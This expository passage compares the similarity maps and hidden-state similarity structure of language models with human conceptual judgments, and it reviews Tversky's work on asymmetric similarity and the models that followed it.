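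The maps all have 66 dimensions because the researchers kept that many for each model to match the human map. To find out what a dimension meant, people looked at the objects that scored highest on it and gave it a label, such as "animal-related". An almond scores mainly on food, and a satellite on electronics and flying. People could describe 60 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's with a single clear label, compared with 62 of the human ones.

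All three maps had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. The models' maps often divided categories more finely than the human map did. ChatGPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, for fruits and vegetables, and for frozen treats and hot drinks.

People relied more on appearance than the models did. Their map included dimensions for white, red and black, and for tubular and rounded shapes, so they might group two objects because both were red. ChatGPT-3.5's map had no colour dimensions, but the model was given definitions, which need not mention an object's colour. Gemini is better evidence of a difference because it received photographs. Its map had dimensions for roundness and graininess, but still none for red or black.

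The models' choices also depended on fewer attributes at a time than people's did. For a typical object, 3 to 8 dimensions preserved nearly all of the predictive power of ChatGPT-3.5's map, compared with 2 to 10 for Gemini's and 7 to 13 for the human map.

The models' maps also explained the models' own choices less fully than the human map explained people's. The human map predicted 64.1% of new human choices, and inconsistency in people's answers set a limit of about 67.2%. ChatGPT-3.5's map predicted 56.7% of its choices against a limit of 65.1%, and Gemini's predicted 63.4% against a limit of 73.8%. Since guessing gives 33.3%, the human map covered about 91% of the distance from chance to the limit, and each model's map covered about 74%. Some of what looks alien in the models' maps may therefore be due to poor fit.

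### Smell, touch and movement

People learn about other things besides colour through their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on 4,442 words and 18 features. Seven features, such as pleasantness and how easily a thing can be imagined, weren't directly about the senses or movement. Six concerned senses, including smell and touch, and five concerned actions with body parts, such as the hands or feet. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0, all from 2022 or 2023.

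GPT-4's ratings were the closest to people's. On all seven non-sensorimotor features, there was no sign that they agreed less with an individual person's ratings than two people's ratings agreed with each other. The same was true for four of the six senses but only two of the five kinds of movement. GPT-3.5 met this standard on only four features, all non-sensorimotor.

Xu and colleagues also treated each word's ratings as coordinates and calculated the distances between words. They compared the models' distances with people's using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of pairwise similarities or distances without making a map. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor features, and 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and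 movement. The claim that language models lack human-like sensory knowledge thus fits Google's early models much better than OpenAI's, though all four were weak on movement.

At first the models replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The answers therefore measure the models' knowledge of human experience.

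Unlike Marjieh and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found signs that training on images helped. The more closely a feature was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between features. For Gemini and PaLM 2, the figure was 26%. But these models differ in many ways besides training on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compares four groups of more closely matched models, with and without vision. On questions about perception, vision raised accuracy by an average of only 2.32 percentage points.

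A model trained on text alone can predict a good deal about how people judge pictures. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used similarities between the internal representations of object descriptions in Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, to predict human odd-one-out choices about photographs. The predictions matched 52.4% of those choices, a little over halfway from chance to the human limit of 67.2%.

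Further training can also close much of the gap in sensorimotor ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The distances calculated from its sensorimotor ratings of 1,572 English words had a correlation of only 0.19 with those calculated from people's ratings. The correlation rose to 0.72 after training on human ratings of other words, and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ratings alone. The model could evidently produce the human pattern without a body. But training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so the model had partly learned how to do the rating task.

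### Do newer models come closer?

All the models behind these maps were old by 2026, but some evidence suggests that their successors match people better. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, the similarity patterns of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were all significantly closer to people's than those of GPT-3.5. Taste was one of the weakest domains for the early models. *TasteBench* (2026) compared newer models with tasters of plant-based foods, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 65.4% of product pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for the median untrained taster.

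*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) is the most thorough comparison, and concerns abstract ideas such as justice. In it, 21 models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings correlated 0.76 with people's, against a human limit of 0.87, and larger models generally did better.

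The researchers had started with a freer task, asking the models to list properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and word associations. For each type, they checked whether the models used it for the same nouns as people did. The average correlation was at most 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. A second listing experiment with different words gave almost the same result.

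On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models achieved 78% of the human limit when rating features but only 32% when listing properties. A map calculated from the ratings could therefore look quite human even though one calculated from the lists would not. GPT-3's maps also changed with the format of the question, and these results suggest that later models' maps still depend on how the models are questioned.

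Chlapanis and colleagues also found that the models' lists resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. Similar training data may be one reason. So if several models produce the same map, we can't take that as a sign that people would too.

### Agreement with people as a test

Agreement with people is evidence that a model's map contains real structure, because random errors in the model's ratings would not arrange rocks by lightness and grain size as people do. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since the map may be inaccurate or may accurately represent a model that judges similarity differently from people. Even when agreement is high, the model may only be reproducing what people have written.

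The level of agreement also depends on what we compare. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models often matched people's ratings of sentences much better than they matched the similarities between sentences. Some of this drop is mathematically expected. Suppose a model's ratings on one attribute correlate 0.8 with people's. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the distances between items calculated from them correlate only about 0.6, because each distance combines the errors of two ratings. Agreement between two groups of people drops in the same way, so we should compare the model's figure with theirs. In this study, the models still agreed with people less than groups of people agreed with each other.

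Calculating distances from ratings with the usual formula also means assuming that every feature matters equally, so smell counts as much as sight when we compare two words. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that a chosen measure isn't guaranteed in advance to correspond to anything psychological. Low agreement may therefore reflect the formula more than the model, which is a reason to ask for similarity judgments directly.

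Procrustes alignment is a stricter test when researchers check it on items they didn't use to choose the rotation. Christiansen and colleagues did this with older models' internal representations of 20,000 words, which they aligned with a map computed from the database Wikidata. They found the best rotation for 80% of the words and applied it to the other 4,000. For the best model, more than 60% of these words landed among the 50 nearest neighbours of their correct position, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Researchers comparing a model's map with a human one could also hold back a fifth of the items.

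Agreement will become a weaker test if developers train models to produce it. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, have already trained a model this way using the 66 human dimensions. For each triplet, they worked out which dimension best explained the human choice and turned it into a written reason for the model to learn from. They then compared the trained model with separate brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, and found that its representations had become more like the human ones. A map of such a model would also need to be checked against separate data, in this case human judgments that were not used to train it.

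## Do the maps match the model's internal states?

Psychologists have seldom been able to compare a map of someone's similarity judgments with activity in that person's brain. Brain scanners allow only a rough comparison, because they record the combined activity of very many neurons and miss most of the detail. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such work, describes how Edelman and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to activity in people's visual cortex and found the objects arranged much as they are on maps made from similarity judgments. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, people's similarity judgments of everyday objects also matched activity in large parts of the visual cortex, and the match began about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

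Language models with published weights allow a much more exact check, because researchers can copy out every number in every hidden state.

### Comparing two tables

A similarity judgment is one number for a pair of words, so it can't be compared directly with a hidden state, which is thousands of numbers for a single word. Representational similarity analysis calculates the similarity between the hidden states of each pair of words, then compares those similarities with the judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the idea of comparing relations to a 1970 paper by Shepard and Susan Chipman. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists other uses, such as comparing a brain with a computer model or one species with another.

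Suppose a model has answered questions about four words, and we have also calculated the similarity of their hidden states.

| Pair | Similarity from answers | Similarity from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| violin, trumpet | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| violin, cat | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| violin, dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| trumpet, cat | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| trumpet, dog | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat, dog | 0.6 | 0.6 |

We leave out each word's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the result. Both columns average 0.3. To get the correlation, we subtract 0.3 from every number, multiply the two results in each row, and add up the products, which gives 0.25. The squared differences from the average add up to 0.38 in the first column and 0.22 in the second, so the correlation is

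0.25 / √(0.38 × 0.22) = 0.86.

This apparent close agreement comes entirely from the difference between pairs of the same kind and mixed pairs. Among the four mixed pairs, each an instrument and an animal, the correlation is −0.52. A high correlation may therefore show only that the answers and the hidden states both separate a few broad categories.

Because the method uses the judgments as they were before scaling, a poor match can't be the fault of squeezing them into two dimensions.

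### Seventeen million answers

Schiekiera and colleagues used this method to compare eight open models' answers with their hidden states, which, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had done before. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights and included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each model did two tasks with the same 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, it picked two words from a list of 16, and in the free-association task, it gave five words of its own. The researchers ran 12.5 million forced-choice trials and 5 million free-association trials.

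A noun's hidden state depends on the surrounding text, so the researchers obtained it in four ways. The first was to average it over 50 web sentences containing the noun. The other three were to take it from the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", from the forced-choice instructions without the list of candidates, and from the free-association instructions. They did this at each of the models' 28 to 42 layers, so each noun had more than a hundred hidden states in each model.

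For comparison, the researchers correlated the hidden-state similarities with three sets of similarities that did not come from the model's answers. One came from FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, and another from BERT, an early language model from Google. The third was the average of the hidden-state similarities in the other seven models. The table shows correlations averaged over models and layers.

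| Source of the similarities | All four ways | 50 web sentences | The other three ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other models | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Forced choice clearly reveals something about the hidden states, but with a correlation of 0.43, it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in their similarities. Free association did no better than FastText, which uses no information about the model.

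Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks mainly to how much the answers to different cues overlap. In free association, the more than 600 answers to each cue contained only about 22 different words on average, so many pairs of cues share none and get the same similarity of zero. Asking more times adds few new words because the model tends to repeat its answers. In forced choice, all 4,999 other nouns appear once as candidates for each cue, and the model picks about 610 of them. Two cues with unrelated picks would still share about 74 by chance (610 × 610 / 4,999). The actual overlap can be larger or smaller, so it carries information about distant pairs as well as close ones.

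A comparison of nearest neighbours supports this explanation. For each noun, the researchers took the five nouns with the most similar hidden states and checked how many were also among the five most similar in the model's answers. The overlap was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association, compared with about 0.1% by chance. With the nearest 200 nouns, the overlap for forced choice rose to 29%, while free association did best with small numbers of neighbours. Free association is thus nearly as good as forced choice at finding a noun's nearest neighbours, but worse at ranking the other nouns.

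The questions differed in content too. The forced-choice instructions were to pick words that were "most similar or closely related", while the free-association instructions were to give whatever came to mind first. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap is due to this difference.

### What the models have in common

The average of the other seven models predicted a model's hidden-state similarities much better than the model's own answers did. The comparison somewhat favors the average, which combines about 250 tables, one for each layer of each model, and this removes most of the noise. The answers are noisier because each noun appeared only once among the candidates for any given cue. Still, a correlation of 0.74 shows that the models arrange common nouns in largely the same way.

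The answers might still reveal a part of the arrangement that is specific to the model. To find out, the researchers fitted a formula for predicting hidden-state similarity on 4,000 of the nouns and tested it on the other 1,000. The formula explained 56.9% of the variation using only FastText, BERT and the average of the other models, and 58.7% when they added the model's own answers from both tasks. Forced choice alone accounts for about 18%, so roughly nine tenths of what the answers reveal was already available from other sources. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 2 with hidden states from the web sentences, where adding the answers explained another 15.9% of the variation.

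This matters most for closed models, which are the main reason for asking about similarity. To learn how a closed model arranges common nouns, it might be better to average the hidden states of several open models than to ask the closed model for similarity judgments. That would work only if the closed model resembles the open ones as much as they resemble each other, and it wouldn't show how the closed model differs from them.

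Each model's answers are distinctive. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a program to recognise which of the eight models had produced a word's pattern of similarities. For words it had not seen, it was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Yet these distinctive answers added little to the prediction of hidden states. Much of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they respond to a list, for example which positions they favour, rather than from how they represent the nouns.

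Other evidence suggests that models converge. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu and colleagues gave 67 open models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them supply the word. For each model, they made a table of the similarities between its hidden states at the end of each description, then compared the tables across models. Models that found the right word more than 70% of the time had similar tables, while those that found it less than half the time had tables that differed from those of the good models and from each other. Models whose tables were closer to that of Llama 3 70B tended to do better on a range of other language and reasoning tests (rank correlation 0.83).

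Models may converge because there is one especially good way to arrange concepts and capable models find it. Or they may agree mainly on whatever is easiest to learn from text, as *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests. In that case, the shared part of the arrangement would include obvious distinctions, such as the one between animals and tools, and we could learn little about finer distinctions from a large correlation between models.

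### Choices that change the answer

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* warns that the choice of layer and how a model splits words into tokens can substantially change the similarities. Schiekiera and colleagues' results also differed widely between setups. Averaged over layers, the correlation between forced choice and hidden states was 0.55 for Gemma 2 with the forced-choice instructions, but only 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with the web sentences.

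The best layer also depends on the surrounding text. Forced choice matched the hidden states best about 30% of the way through the network with the three short prompts, and about 72% with the web sentences. One likely reason is that ordinary sentences bring in other senses and topics. The hidden state for "crane" in a sentence about a building site also reflects the building site, and averaging over 50 sentences mixes these influences.

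Xu and colleagues found that a model's similarity table depends less on the surrounding text once there is enough of it. Before each new description, they gave the model example descriptions paired with the correct words. Llama 3 70B's similarity table after one example correlated 0.80 with its table after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples.

Reporting only the best of many combinations of layer and prompt makes the match look closer than it is. It is fairer to choose the layer and prompt using some of the words and report the correlation for the other words.

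The results also depend on the measure of similarity. Hidden states in language models tend to point in roughly the same direction, whatever the word. Suppose "violin" has the hidden state (10, 1) and "dog" has (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, even though their second numbers, the only ones that differ, are opposite. If the average over all words is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine becomes −1. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average before calculating cosines. Without this step, their full formula explained only 50.3% of the variation in hidden-state similarity, and the model's own answers contributed 1.0 percentage point instead of 1.8.

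Straight-line distances avoid this problem, because subtracting the same numbers from every point doesn't change them. They are still sensitive to any number that varies much more than the others.

### When matching tables mislead

Two systems can produce similar tables for different reasons. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute contradictory findings in the field partly to items whose attributes are correlated. If every animal in a set of photographs is brown and every vehicle is red, a system that compares only colours and one that compares only kinds of object would produce the same table. A related paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, shows that systems that classify objects differently can easily get high similarity scores.

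The best remedy is to choose items whose attributes vary independently, such as brown and red animals together with brown and red vehicles. Another remedy is to repeat the analysis within each category. When Schiekiera and colleagues did this, forced choice matched the hidden states better than free association in 20 of 21 categories, so its advantage does not come only from telling broad categories apart. The advantage was largest for abstract nouns, at about 0.3 for words about thinking and feeling, and smaller for plants, animals and food.

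A second objection is that the features that account for most of the variation in the hidden state may not be the ones that matter most for behaviour. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of its input. One was easy, requiring only a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was hard, like checking whether exactly one of two switches is on. The network learned to report both perfectly, yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for only about 5%.

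Squared distances add up the differences on each feature, so the easy feature counted about ten times as much in the similarity table. As a result, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look much alike, partly because there are several ways to compute it. Similarly, if a language model represents danger weakly but still uses it in its answers, a table of hidden-state similarities might not show it.

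The easy feature did affect the network's behaviour, so the tables were incomplete but not wrong, and Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that such comparisons are useless. Switching to another measure of similarity is unlikely to solve the problem, because a measure that ignored how much each feature varies would give random noise as much weight as everything else.

The third objection goes further, because a network's answers do not determine its similarity table. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and its hidden states for the items A, B and C are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so A is closer to B than to C. If we multiply the first unit's values by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the outputs stay the same, but B moves to (10, 0), and A is now much closer to C than to B. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove that changes of this general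 kind can produce almost any arrangement of hidden states in a simple class of networks. They demonstrate this by arranging a network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data.

Circular attributes such as hue bring a further ambiguity, because the same information can produce different maps. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a network with four units, each of which responds most strongly to one direction on a circle. The four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and so are four test directions. If the two sets coincide, each test direction activates a single unit, so all pairs have a similarity of zero. Turning the units' preferences by 45 degrees makes each test direction activate two units equally, without changing the network's information about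 direction. Neighbouring directions then have a similarity of 0.5 and opposite ones a similarity of zero. Scaling these similarities produces a square with the directions in the right order, while scaling the original ones produces four equally distant points with no order.

Training probably rules out most of the possibilities these examples show. In the network with the stretched unit, a small error in the weights leading out of that unit has ten times the effect on the output. Braun and colleagues prove that, in their simple networks, the solutions least affected by random errors in the weights all share one similarity table, which reflects the task. Training also tends to favour networks with small weights, which may be one reason different language models converge.

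High and low correlations should therefore be interpreted differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports experiments in which networks with almost identical representations nearly always performed alike, but many networks with quite different representations also performed alike. The correlation of 0.43 for forced choice is far below a near-identical match. It doesn't establish whether the answers come from the particular similarities the researchers measured or from somewhere else. Even a model that relied entirely on those hidden states could weight their features differently when it answers.

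### Changing the hidden states

All these comparisons are correlational, so they can't show whether a model uses an arrangement. To test that, Ku and colleagues recommend methods such as activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from when it processed another text. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest altering or removing parts of the hidden states and collecting the similarity judgments again, but leave this to future work.

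Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) come close in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They studied 32 scales with opposite ends, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, mainly in two Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion weights. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the hidden state of one word from that of the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the space of hidden states. The positions of 360 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings of the same words, at more than 0.8 for the best scales and more than 0.3 for the worst.

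The directions are not independent. If the cosine between beautiful–ugly and soft–hard is 0.5, moving a word one unit towards "beautiful" also moves it half a unit towards "soft". The researchers asked the models whether they associated a word such as "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". They then shifted the word's hidden state towards "beautiful" by a third of its length and asked again. They did this for every word and every pair of scales, in both directions. The larger the cosine between two scales, the more a shift along one changed the answers on the other. They applied the shift only where the word appeared in the prompt, so it could affect the answer only through the model's later processing of that word.

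This is good evidence that the models use the directions when they answer. The effects were roughly ten times weaker in the 70-billion-weight model, but so were the effects on the scale the researchers had targeted, which suggests that such shifts affect the larger model less in general. The experiment tests the angles between attributes but not the distances between items. And because the models answered questions about attributes, we don't know whether their similarity judgments would have changed in the same way.

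The result may not hold in other cases, because a pattern that is easy to find in hidden states may have little effect on what the model outputs. Researchers often look for such patterns with linear probes, formulas trained to read an attribute off a hidden state. According to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), the directions that probes find often have little effect on a model's output. In its experiments, restricting probes to directions that do affect the output raised median success in steering models by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy in detecting the attribute by only 3%.

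We could test a similarity map directly by changing one of the model's hidden states. We would first make a map of 50 animals from the model's ratings. We would then shift the hidden state of "horse" part of the way towards that of "whale" and ask the model to compare "horse" with the other 48 animals again. If the map reflects what the model uses, we can predict the new ratings by moving the horse's point part of the way towards the whale's. "Horse" should become more like "dolphin" and less like "cow", by amounts we can calculate beforehand. We would also need to make equally large shifts in random directions as a control, since any disturbance might change the ratings somewhat.

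The shifts should be small. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the others, making that feature look like the only one that matters. Even a successful test would cover only the dimensions on the map, so it would not reveal any other way the model compares animals.

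## What happens when A is more like B than B is like A?

A respondent might say that a pony is very like a horse, but a horse is only somewhat like a pony. An ordinary map can't show this difference, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions, however many dimensions the map has. Stress doesn't reveal it either, because analysts usually average the two answers before scaling.

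In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky pointed out that similarity statements have a direction. We say that an ellipse is like a circle or that a son resembles his father, but seldom the reverse. In "A is like B", A is the subject and B is the referent, and people tend to choose the more prominent thing as the referent.

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this with 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other, such as Belgium and Luxembourg. For each pair, they asked 69 Israeli students whether they preferred "A is similar to B" or "B is similar to A". Sixty-six students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China", and three preferred the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first.

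A preference between sentences might reflect only habits of speech, so Tversky and Gati also collected ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, one group in each order. The average similarity rating was higher when the less prominent country came first (*t*(20) = 2.92). Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The difference in Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* was small, though, at 0.42 points. North Korea's similarity to China averaged 14.2 and China's to North Korea 13.1, while a few pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, differed slightly in the opposite direction. The averages for different pairs ranged from about 3 for the Soviet Union and Israel to about 17 for the United States and Canada. A map of these countries would therefore look much the same whichever order the analyst used.

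### Asymmetric mistakes

Asymmetry appears in people's confusions as well as their ratings. Rothkopf played the pairs of Morse signals in both orders and had listeners say whether the two signals were the same, but the maps that Shepard and Kruskal made of the confusions can't show effects of order. Tversky returned to the original table and examined the 555 pairs of signals that differ in length. Listeners said "same" more often when the shorter signal came first in 336 of these pairs, and more often when the longer one came first in 181. The other 38 were ties. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, and it rose to 4.7 when the longer signal contained the shorter one.

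These counts show a consistent asymmetry, but its cause is unclear. Nobody had told the listeners which signal to compare with which, and the order in which they heard the signals might matter for other reasons, such as fading memory.

An experiment by Tversky and Yoav Cohen ruled out that explanation for printed letters. In it, 32 people saw two block letters flashed one after the other and said whether they were identical. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. The standard always came first for half of the people and second for the other half. People mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the standard contained that letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when that letter contained the standard.

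### The contrast model

Tversky explained these results with the contrast model, which describes each item as a set of features instead of a point. The similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*).

Here *A* ∩ *B* is the set of features that *a* and *b* share, *A* − *B* is the set that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* is the set that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are weights.

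Asymmetry requires one more assumption, that people pay more attention to the subject of a comparison than to the referent, so that *α* is larger than *β*. In Tversky and Gati's example, a toy train is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of the toy's features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks, and people pay more attention to those features when the real train is the subject.

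Suppose a small and a large country share features with a total salience of 5. The small country's distinctive features add up to 2 and the large country's to 6, and the weights are *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2. The similarity of the small country to the large one is

5 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.2,

and the similarity of the large country to the small one is

5 − 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.2.

The negative score has no special meaning because the scale has no fixed zero. The two scores average 1.0. If two equally prominent countries also had shared features totaling 5, but each had distinctive features totaling 4, they would score 1.0 in both directions. A map made from averages would show the same distance between the countries in each pair, so it would lose the large difference between the first pair's two scores.

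The model also predicts that asymmetry should disappear when the items are equally prominent, or when the question has no direction, as in "how similar are *a* and *b* to each other?" The respondent then has no reason to focus on one item more than the other, so *α* equals *β*.

### How robust is the effect?

Other psychologists have had trouble reproducing the asymmetry in ratings. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale. Pairs of animals averaged 4.88 in both orders when students rated them in a separate block. Pairs of countries averaged 5.48 when the more prominent country was the referent and 5.39 when it was the subject, but the difference was not reliable. A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 pairs of words such as "zebra" and "skunk", also found no systematic asymmetry.

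An effect appeared only when the same people rated each pair in one order and then immediately in the other. Their similarity ratings averaged 4.22 when the more prominent item was the referent and 3.97 when it was the subject. Hearing both questions in a row may have drawn their attention to the direction of the comparison, but it may also have suggested that the experimenters wanted two different answers.

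Aguilar and Medin did find support for the assumption that people attend more to the subject's features than to the referent's. When people listed features while judging similarity, they named more distinctive features of the subject than of the referent in 23 of 29 pairs. This difference evidently had little effect on their similarity ratings.

Direction can matter more when people compare relationships. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) collected about 50 ratings in each order for 500 comparisons between pairs of words. The order made a significant difference in 77 comparisons, when about 25 would be expected by chance. People gave an average rating of 4.76 out of 7 when they saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", but 2.36 in the reverse order. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair makes people think of a particular relationship.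 Anger takes away the wish to smile, much as exhaustion takes away the wish to run, so the pairs match in that order. When "exhausted : run" comes first, people may instead think that running causes exhaustion, which doesn't match the second pair because smiling doesn't cause anger.

### Adding density or bias to a map

One reply to Tversky keeps the map but changes how distances turn into judgments. In 1978 the psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed that people make finer distinctions where a map is crowded, which makes items there seem less alike. In the form that Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, gives, the judged dissimilarity is

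*d*′(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*x*, *y*) + *aD*(*x*) + *bD*(*y*),

where *d* is the distance on the map and *D* measures density, for example by the number of other items within a certain radius. Suppose *x* and *y* are 3 apart, *x* has five neighbours and *y* has one, and the weights *a* and *b* are 0.2 and 0.1. The dissimilarity of *x* to *y* is then 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.1, and that of *y* to *x* is 3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.7.

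Krumhansl found some support in the Morse data. Listeners confused two signals near the crowded centre of the map less often than two signals equally far apart near its edge. But items in crowded regions often differ from isolated ones in other ways, such as how typical they are.

Corter therefore manipulated density directly. In one experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of 12 ellipses. Nine were the same for everyone, and the other three were near copies of one of two target ellipses. If density affected similarity, the copies should have made that target seem less similar to the rest, but Corter found a small, nonsignificant difference in the opposite direction. Two more experiments with ratings and two with same-different judgments also showed no effect. Density mattered only when people had to identify which letter they had seen. Corter concluded that density affects the choice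 between possible responses and is not an important influence on similarity itself.

Another reply attaches the asymmetry to single items. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes a formula by Eric Holman that Robert Nosofsky took up in 1991:

*p*(*i*, *j*) = *F*[*s*(*i*, *j*) + *r*(*i*) + *c*(*j*)].

The similarity *s* is the same in both directions and can come from a map. The number *r*(*i*) is item *i*'s bias when it comes first, *c*(*j*) is item *j*'s bias when it comes second, and *F* is any function that always increases. A bias here can be any property of a single item that raises or lowers its ratings, such as familiarity, and need not be a mistake.

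Tversky's model has almost the same form. If the salience of separate features simply adds up, we can rewrite it as

*S*(*a*, *b*) = (*θ* + *α* + *β*)*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A*) − *βf*(*B*).

In the example, the small country's features add up to 7 and the large country's to 11, so the similarity of the small country to the large one is 2 × 5 − 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, as before. The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the other two depends on only one item. Asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence for features over maps, because a map with biases can produce the same asymmetries.

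Johannesson simplified the formula to a single prominence score per item. The similarity of *i* to *j* is a symmetric similarity multiplied by *j*'s prominence and divided by *i*'s. Six people rated the similarity of nine countries to one another in both orders. On Johannesson's measure, the average error was 0.043 with prominence scores and 0.154 with plain averages. But extra numbers always improve the fit. Johannesson also let the symmetric similarities take any values instead of calculating them from a map, so the result doesn't show that a map would fit them.

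### Splitting the table in two

An analyst can also separate the asymmetry from the rest of the data without a theory of what causes it. Constantine and Gower (1978), in *Graphical Representation of Asymmetric Matrices*, split a table into a symmetric part, the average for each pair, and a skew-symmetric part, half the difference between the two directions. Suppose a model has rated three countries as follows.

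| Pair | Smaller country as subject | Larger country as subject | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, Belgium | 16 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Belgium, France | 13 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Luxembourg, France | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The averages can go into ordinary scaling. In this case, one score per country is enough to reproduce the last column: −1 for Luxembourg, 0 for Belgium and 1 for France. Each half-difference is the larger country's score minus the smaller country's. A map of the averages, together with these scores, preserves everything in the table.

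One score per item isn't always enough to describe the asymmetries. If the model had judged France to be more like Luxembourg than the reverse, and the other two pairs had stayed the same, the asymmetries would form a cycle, which single scores can't represent. For such cases, Constantine and Gower draw a second diagram, in which the area of the triangle formed by two items and the origin represents their asymmetry. If all the points lie on a straight line, one score per item is enough. They applied this method to data from experiments in which smelling one odour made another harder to detect. For one set of seven odours, the diagram accounted for 87% of the sum of squared asymmetries, and the points lay close to a line.

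CRAN's *Visualizing Asymmetry* (2026), a guide to an R software package, measures how much asymmetry a table contains by comparing the sums of squares of its symmetric and asymmetric parts. In a table of students moving between five European countries, asymmetry accounts for 20.5% of the total. With ratings, this percentage depends on where the scale starts. In the table of three countries, asymmetry accounts for 1.4% of the raw sum of squares, but 15.5% once we subtract the average rating of 11.3 from every entry. The second figure is more useful for judging a map, because a map shows how pairs differ from each other, not how high the ratings are overall.

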